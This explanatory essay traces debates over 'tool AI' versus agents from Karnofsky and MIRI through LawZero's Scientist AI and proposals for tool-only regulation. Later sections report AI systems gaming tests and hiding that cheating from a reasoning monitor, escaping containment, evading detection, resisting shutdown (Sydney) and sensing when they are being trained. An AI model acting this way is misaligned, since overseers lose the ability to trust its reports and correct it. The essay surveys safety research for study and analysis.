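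He explained the last change in October 2013, in a discussion with Karnofsky and others that appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He thought nobody else would make the technical progress, and that some strategic insights would come only from trying to design a Friendly AI. Technical work also attracted cleverer people and got more attention from universities. Other groups had also taken over much of what SI used to do. CFAR taught rationality, while the Centre for Effective Altruism and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford handled community-building and strategy.

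Karnofsky probably caused little of this change. His essay mentioned that SI was spinning off a rationality group, so the essay cannot have caused that. The turn to mathematics fits what Muehlhauser had said in July 2012, that SI was building a movement until it could afford a research team. Karnofsky may have sped up the changes, and he had complained that SI spent too little of its time on AI or theory. But he had also predicted that Friendliness theory would most likely be irrelevant, and MIRI was now relying on it more than before.

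### The conversations of 2013 and 2014

Karnofsky asked for the October 2013 meeting because he and two friends kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, and he wanted to hear what the strategy was. The friends were Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student there. MIRI (2014) published a list of their disagreements with Yudkowsky, which all the participants approved.

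Karnofsky agreed that someone would have to solve the philosophical problems behind Friendly AI if they turned out to matter. He thought people would do it far better later, with advanced tools and a real AI to experiment on. Yudkowsky replied that AI might advance so fast that there would be no time left to use the tools once they were good enough. He also doubted that anyone could make tools that were both safe and very helpful with these problems.

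Yudkowsky said that people might be able to build an oracle, a question-answering machine, with no goals, but that it would take about 50 years longer than building a Friendly AI. His main objection was that someone else would build something dangerous first. This surprised Amodei, who had thought Yudkowsky considered a goal-free oracle unsafe or incoherent. Yudkowsky also expected people and AIs to develop advanced AI together, and he didn't see how a machine without goals could help to design anything. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that programmers already use software to help them write software.

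Yudkowsky and Amodei then argued about whether people could tell what a planning machine's plans would do. Yudkowsky imagined asking for a way to cure malaria and receiving code that also contained the seed of a small AI. The machine would not hide this part, but it might label it a "malaria curing efficiency modulator" and explain it in a way too hard to follow, and people would run the code anyway. Amodei suggested asking the machine to predict what would happen with and without that part, since the two futures would look very different. Yudkowsky agreed that people might catch the problem this way, unless someone had limited the machine's predictions to one year ahead because that seemed safer.

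Amodei thought the whole disagreement depended on transparency, or how well people can understand a system's inner workings. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency had proved easier too. He was not hopeful, because AI researchers generally found something that worked before trying to understand it. But he thought the enthusiasm for neural networks that nobody understood had passed, and suggested that neural networks had lost. Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right, so Yudkowsky had more reason to worry about transparency than he realised.

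Yudkowsky's standard example of a badly chosen goal was an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so fills the universe with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei were too relaxed about this whole class of failure, which they both found implausible.

Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met again on 16 January 2014 to talk about existential risk in general. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), they misunderstood each other for much of the early discussion. Karnofsky took "existential risk" to mean events that would kill everyone more or less at once, while the other two meant anything that would leave humanity far short of its potential, even if nobody died.

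Karnofsky preferred to talk about global catastrophes because he doubted anyone could predict which disasters people would recover from. In the transcript by Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), he drew a pie chart for bioterrorism and another for climate change, each with only a thin slice for extinction. Yudkowsky did not dispute the charts. He thought the events that decided humanity's future would probably be unprecedented, such as an AI improving itself.

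All three still rejected Pascal's mugging, and they agreed that a donor has to ask whether a cause is neglected, which Bostrom's much-cited essay *Astronomical Waste* does not discuss. Karnofsky said there was "not nearly enough funding" for existential risks, and that he expected to support some work on them. They disagreed about how much anyone could know about the future. Karnofsky thought people had a very bad record of planning where civilisation should go and a very good record of simply doing useful things. Yudkowsky asked whether their different pictures of how AI would develop explained the whole disagreement, and Karnofsky said it was possible.

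In emails from the same months, which Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) edited into a dialogue, Karnofsky wrote that reading all of the Sequences was not enough to justify donating to MIRI. He thought a donor without a technical background should either know MIRI's staff well, including how they had tested themselves, or make a serious effort to get the best criticisms from people who understood AI. Until then, he considered it rational to give to a charity like the Against Malaria Foundation, even for someone who cared about future generations. He said that if a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week helping Africa, he would probably tell him to spend the week working as a dentist.

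Muehlhauser largely sympathised with the outsiders. He listed quick checks a busy person might make, such as whether accomplished AI researchers agreed with MIRI, whether its staff had normal credentials, and whether it submitted its arguments to peer review, and MIRI failed most of them. He thought MIRI had to fix this, though he didn't want Yudkowsky to spend time on it. Karnofsky agreed, but said that winning over outsiders was also a way for MIRI to learn where it was wrong.

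### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By then Karnofsky was taking his own advice and asking people who understood AI. In September 2016 he described the result in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, writing that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on the risks of advanced AI, and that this was a major reason Open Philanthropy now funded it.

He told the story at length in a companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had thought the most important fact about MIRI was that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed its arguments. He had assumed that a subject this important must have experts, and that they had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to engage. In 2011 he began to suspect that the difference between tools and agents was one of these counterarguments, so his idea of tool AI was partly a guess about what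 the experts were thinking. MIRI's supporters had no good answer to it, and his friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool intuitive.

Several things proved the guess wrong:

- **Meeting researchers.** Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.
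- ***Superintelligence*.** Bostrom's 2014 book made much the same case as MIRI, though more clearly and carefully. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem in giving machines the right values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher argue from anything like his distinction between tools and agents.
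- **The Puerto Rico conference.** The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, brought researchers together in early 2015 to discuss AI safety. Karnofsky did not read the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom. But the reports he heard convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist.

Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

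All of this is evidence about experts and bears only indirectly on tools, but Karnofsky also gave a technical reason. He now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a reward, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers. In 2012 he had known that either problem was possible but had felt both were unlikely. The second problem is at least as serious for the tool proposal as the first, because the proposal needs a machine that can show its reasoning.

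Karnofsky wrote that he saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, but he did not give up on it altogether. He also did not take back his criticisms of SI as an organisation. He thought MIRI had improved since 2012, especially in its focus, but he added a criticism he had left out of the essay. MIRI's staff, he wrote, had once seemed to think they might build an AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

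Karnofsky partly changed his mind about feedback loops. He had read about the history of philanthropy and science, and found more successes than he had expected from people who relied mainly on reasoning. Bell Labs had produced great value with little competition or accountability, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had argued from simple premises to positions that later generations accepted, such as equal rights for women. Karnofsky still thought feedback loops were powerful and that much of the effective altruism community, a movement of people trying to do the most good, gave them too little weight. He also still rejected the claim that it is irrational for anyone who cares about future generations to give to GiveWell's top charities.

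Karnofsky had already said that his views were wrong. In the document's closing section, "To what extent was I mistaken?", he asked whether he should have changed them sooner, or had held them for bad reasons such as stubbornness or not wanting to associate with low-status people. He didn't feel that either was true. He had talked at length with people who disagreed and had understood their basic logic, but he changed his mind only after seeing new evidence. He acknowledged that others had learned more than he had with similar time and effort.

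This is mostly convincing, since nobody in 2012 could have known how researchers would receive a book that Bostrom had not finished. But Karnofsky already had Yudkowsky's list of AI researchers who had not settled on tools. The list was good evidence against the idea that experts were unworried *because* they expected tools, a guess Karnofsky did not abandon until 2015.

### The grants, and the two sides since

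Open Philanthropy first gave MIRI money in August 2016, with a grant of $500,000, about what SI spent in 2011. It stated strong reservations about MIRI's technical research, which its advisers had reviewed and mostly thought unlikely to help much. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher had been very impressed by one of MIRI's papers, though the advisers on balance remained sceptical. It gave another $2 million or more in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020. Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of the problem, but the old doubt about the usefulness of this kind of theory lasted well into the years of the grants.

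Karnofsky's own view of machines with goals changed further. In 2012 he called it a category error to say that a tool "wants" anything. By 2022 he was arguing on his blog, Cold Takes, that companies could give AI systems dangerous aims by accident. If people train a system by rewarding results that look good to them, he argued, they may also reward it for deceiving them. He used "aims" in the sense that a chess program aims for checkmate, and made no claim about consciousness.

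Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and later joined Amodei's company, Anthropic. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works on the design of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for matching safeguards to the abilities of its models.

MIRI lost confidence that research would be ready in time and turned to politics. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* asked how sure MIRI was that a research organisation could influence policy, and another asked whether working for an international halt to AI progress was the best use of its effort. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call on governments to stop superintelligence development worldwide. Such a ban would apply to Anthropic, where Karnofsky is helping to write the rules for building more powerful models.

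## Tools and agents from 2014 to 2026

Karnofsky's tool AI works out the best action and then shows it to a person. Bostrom gave the idea only a few pages in *Superintelligence* (2014), but he thought such a machine could become dangerous while it was still working out the action, a stage where Karnofsky had not looked for danger.

Bostrom imagined a programmer who writes a formal test of success and leaves the software to find something that passes. One obvious risk is that it finds a solution nobody wanted. A powerful search also has to plan its own work, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing time. He warned that a clever enough search might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. If tools needed internal planning this strong, he thought it would be better to build an agent on purpose,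 because programmers could then see its goals more easily.

This can happen only if the search can do more than calculate. Karnofsky had already told Tallinn that a machine free to gather its own resources would be dangerous, but a program that can only calculate can't buy computers. Bostrom's argument therefore applies to tools whose search can affect the outside world, whether by design or by oversight. That still includes any tool with an internet connection.

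In *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* (2014), her notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace pointed out that it matters what the machine searches for. If you want a lot of paperclips, a machine can look for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if you followed it, or for the message that would produce the most paperclips once you had read it. If it looks for messages, it will favour persuasive ones. If it looks for plans, it gains nothing by making them attractive, since a horrible plan that you would never follow can still get the top score. Grace added that you might still miss something perverse in the instructions. Her distinction gives Karnofsky a good defence against Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative reports, but it covers only the choice of plan, and someone still has to write the explanation of it.

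One of the group's members said he could pause an ordinary problem-solving program halfway and predict its next steps exactly, so he worried only about opaque searches such as neural networks. AI developers then built almost everything on neural networks. Training a neural network is itself a search through an enormous number of possible networks for one that scores well. A later commenter cited *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which warned that this search may find a network with its own goals, and that these may differ from the training goal.

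The LessWrong post *Tools want to become agents* raised a simpler problem. A good plan makes the best use of everything its owner has, including the tool AI itself, so the best plan will often be to turn the tool into an agent and give it the goal. The tool can display this plan openly, and the user can refuse it.

### Why users might not refuse

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat tools at making money and at learning.

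The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much you gain by speeding up part of a process. If a person accounts for half of a trading system's decision time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. In general, if the person accounts for a share *h* of the time, faster software can't speed up the system by more than a factor of 1/*h*. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the total time, so there is more to gain by removing him.

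Accuracy can also favor letting the machine act without a human check. Gwern described "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs proposed the moves and people picked among them. By about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help by preparing openings. This is good evidence that a human check doesn't always help, though chess has a clear winner and nobody disputes the machine's goal.

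The less familiar argument is that a program can learn more efficiently if it chooses its own data. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. It will need around a thousand results from random temperatures, but only about ten if it can choose each temperature and halve the range every time. Gwern gave many examples of programs that do better by choosing which data to study, how long to think, or which part of an image to look at. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, began by predicting the moves in human games. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had reached.

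Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can, and sometimes more, because it can always choose to only communicate. That is true of ability, but Gwern used "action" very broadly. A program that chooses which photograph to study next is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense if a person decides what to do with its answer. The learning argument shows that tool-makers will want some agent-like methods inside the machine, particularly during training, but not that the finished machine must be free to act on the world.

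Gwern's point about Google Maps is a stronger objection to Karnofsky, who had used it as his main example of a tool. Millions of drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic it then measures, and Google presumably keeps testing variations to increase use. Gwern called Google Maps a "secret agent", with the drivers carrying out its actions.

More recent work supports him on learning. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reported that a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it had discovered for itself, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line tasks that it had not trained on.

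### General ability from many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought both sides had pictured the wrong kind of machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started from how people produce AI through research and development. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he argued that research and development consists of tasks, and that AI can automate tasks, including those involved in making better AI. Technology can therefore improve itself without any single self-improving machine. The result would be a growing collection of services that together could do anything an AGI could.

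An Alignment Forum entry edited by Kaj Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Superhuman translation would count as a service, even though it requires detailed knowledge of history and science. Agents could also be services, but progress would not require them.

Bostrom had already objected to a similar idea. He thought that a modern economy contains too many tasks for people to write special software for each, and that the tasks would change before people finished writing it. Drexler proposed automating the writing of the services. This meets the objection about labour but brings back rapid self-improvement, which Bostrom considered the dangerous part. Drexler hoped to spread that self-improvement across many limited systems directed by people.

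According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report, Drexler assumed that even with AI services available, someone would eventually build a self-improving agent, and that it could go as badly as Bostrom feared. He hoped that by then people would have superintelligent services to help them detect and contain it.

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. In *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model still fitted quite well, though language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He was right that general ability could arrive without one machine pursuing a single goal. But one model now translates, writes code and gives medical advice, which is closer to the general system Karnofsky had in mind than to a set of separate services.

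### How the predictions did

For a few years, Karnofsky's "default picture" of AGI looked like a very good guess. Developers trained language models to predict the next piece of text, and the models gained broad abilities in the process. Nobody gave them an explicit goal in the outside world, and they did nothing until someone typed a request.

In his third objection, Karnofsky had also suggested that people who tried to make AI useful might build in something like Friendliness along the way. This happened to a surprising degree. Companies asked people to rate a model's answers and trained it towards the ones they preferred, which made it both more helpful and more polite. Nate Soares of MIRI had illustrated the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal with the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse tells to fill a cauldron. A machine that maximises the probability of a full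 cauldron has reason to keep pouring until the room floods. In 2023, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the tool prediction argued that if it were so hard to point an intelligent system at a common-sense goal, GPT-4 should already be making this kind of silly mistake, which it mostly was not.

This counts against one reason for expecting disaster, that machines would take instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence about whether a machine that understands what you want will do it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a research charity founded by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that models trained to please learn to "care" about the effects of their answers, which leads to flattery and to goals nobody intended. Karnofsky was right that usefulness and good behaviour would develop together, but people can only reward the behaviour they notice, and Gwern noted that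 human raters easily fall for answers that are fluent but wrong.

Other predictions were less accurate. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that few programs worked out their own methods from just the rules and a goal. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did this in chess, starting from random play, and overtook Stockfish, the leading program, after about four hours of training. Karnofsky's reasoning partly held up, since a computer can simulate a chessboard perfectly but not the world. However, trial and error doesn't always need a perfect simulation. Developers have used it to train language models in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

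Tallinn was also right to doubt that people would leave a tool as it was. Auto-GPT, a program like the "master" he described, appeared in March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4. It prompted a language model for the next step, carried out that step, gave the model the result and prompted it again.

That April, Ben West (2023) asked who had been right in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* One person in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion thought both sides were "fairly wrong", because AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Others disagreed, arguing that the models were predicting humans, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had already tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Another commenter thought the world was plainly heading for the agents MIRI had feared. He said he would admit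 to having been very wrong if the best systems in five years were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people, and nobody had coordinated to slow AI development.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio described incidents from the previous few months in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. All of these behaviours require an agent to take many steps on its own.

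Even when an agent behaves well, working with it differs from the arrangement Karnofsky proposed, in which the user reads a plan before anything happens. A programmer gives an agent a task, and the agent has usually written and run a good deal of code before the programmer looks at it. People often review what an agent has done instead of deciding beforehand whether it should act.

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its makers want. They cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. They also say that companies are trying to build agents anyway, because customers want them. This second point, which Gwern and Tallinn had already made, is enough to explain most of what happened.

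### Whether the machine explains itself honestly

Tool AI also requires an honest report of the system's reasoning. Today's models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which in 2012 might have looked like the display Karnofsky wanted. But the same trained network produces both this text and the answer, so training can change what the network writes without changing what it does.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe a model at OpenAI that sometimes cheated while training on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. The researchers had a second model read the reasoning and penalised the first one for such passages. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning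 it. They recommended that developers avoid strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

Yudkowsky had argued that a machine that chooses its words by their effects might mislead its user. In this experiment, training selected the model's words by their effects, so his concern applies even though the experiment doesn't show that the model had a long-term plan to deceive anyone. A company that wants honest reports has to avoid rewarding reports for looking good, which is hard when it also wants customers to like them.

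### A scientist with nothing to gain

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the tool proposal with this problem in mind. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. A world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions.

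The system gives each theory a probability based on how well it explains the data and how plausible it was beforehand. To answer a question, it takes the answer that each theory implies and weights it by the theory's probability:

P(answer | question, data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose an agent proposes installing new software in a hospital. One theory, with a probability of 70%, implies a 1% chance of serious harm. Another, with a probability of 30%, implies a 40% chance. The Scientist AI would report 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%. A system that used only the most probable theory would report 1%, and a hospital that accepted risks of up to 5% would allow the installation.

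AIXI weighs possible explanations in a similar way, but chooses the actions that bring it the most reward. Bengio's design makes predictions without seeking reward. Nobody can compute the sum over all theories exactly, so a neural network would learn to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues argue that the training has a single correct solution, and that more computing power should bring the network closer to it, making the system safer and more accurate.

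They suggest using it to help human scientists, to help researchers build more advanced AI safely, and to check the actions of agents. The last use is a real change from 2012, when Karnofsky's safeguard was a person who understood the plan. Tallinn had pointed out that people are slow. A Scientist AI could estimate the probability that an action would cause harm and block it without making anyone wait, but people would then have to trust the estimate instead of the plan.

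For forecasts that might fulfil themselves, such as a prediction that swings an election, the Scientist AI can be designed to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect. In the earlier example of the bank, it would report the 10% chance of failure that holds if nobody sees the forecast, which removes the incentive to cause a run. The user still wouldn't learn what publishing the forecast would do, so Bengio and colleagues would add a second copy of the system to hold back answers whose effects would be unacceptable.

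LawZero published a fuller argument on 2 July 2026, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make two main changes to ordinary training:

- **They separate facts from what people say.** If someone writes online that he would do anything to survive, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. The Predictor, as they call the central part of the system, learns that someone wrote this, and treats it as something to explain.
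- **They never train on the consequences of an answer.** The Predictor may forecast what its own answers will do, but its makers don't use those results to adjust it. A bank run that made a forecast come true would therefore earn it nothing.

Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that it never develops preferences, whereas older oracle proposals relied on confining a finished superintelligence. If a task needs an agent, they would put the goal-seeking part in separate code that people can inspect, with the Predictor controlling what it may do. LawZero's *Research* page describes a similar setup for creative work, in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator evaluates them.

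They also prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor would let serious harm through only if it underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among untrained networks and that nothing in the training favours them. If a network had an independent one-in-ten chance of making a dangerous mistake on each of ten questions, it would make all ten only once in ten billion tries. But a hidden goal would be a common cause of such mistakes, so they would not be independent. The proof therefore depends on the assumption that training does not favour a hidden goal. Wei Dai's warning about security proofs applies here too.

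The podcast host Rob Wiblin gives two other criticisms in a summary of his 2026 interview with Bengio. Some people doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice. Others expect it to arrive too late, because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). That is very little compared with the budgets of the companies it hopes to influence. Bengio responds to the complaint that the world wants agents by saying that an honest Predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its guarantees.

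A LawZero study of existing models gives another reason for caution. Researchers blanked out part of open models' internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the models read a particular sentence. They then asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish blanking from noise. Developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise afterwards. A model might therefore be able to work out whether it is being trained, and a tool that behaves well only under those conditions would pass its tests.

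### Making tools the rule

Karnofsky expected tools to come first because programmers would naturally build them, whereas today's advocates of tool AI want governments to require them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He would allow powerful AI that lacks at least one of these, and would use limits on computing power and strict legal liability for developers to prevent systems that combine all three.

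Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, also argues that tools can provide most of what people want from AI, such as new medicines. He told CNBC in 2025 that even a self-driving car could count as a tool if its makers could reliably guarantee human control. This definition is looser than Karnofsky's, since the car acts on its own. It is also more cautious, because Karnofsky was willing to build a fully general planner as long as it only gave advice.

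The main objection to tool AI is that a company or an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Gwern's example was the American drone programme, which struggled to find enough pilots to supervise its aircraft while officials promised that a person would always make the decision. Tegmark replies that neither the United States nor China gains by winning a race to build something it can't control. That gives both governments a reason to restrain their own companies, but only if they believe they would lose control, and many people in the industry don't believe that.

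Enforcement would also be difficult, because the step from tool to agent can be small. Auto-GPT was a program that repeatedly prompted an existing model for its next action. A law against autonomy would have to be enforced against everyone who could write such a program. Limits on computing power are easier to enforce, since few companies can make or buy the chips for the largest models, but they would restrict very capable tools as well as agents.
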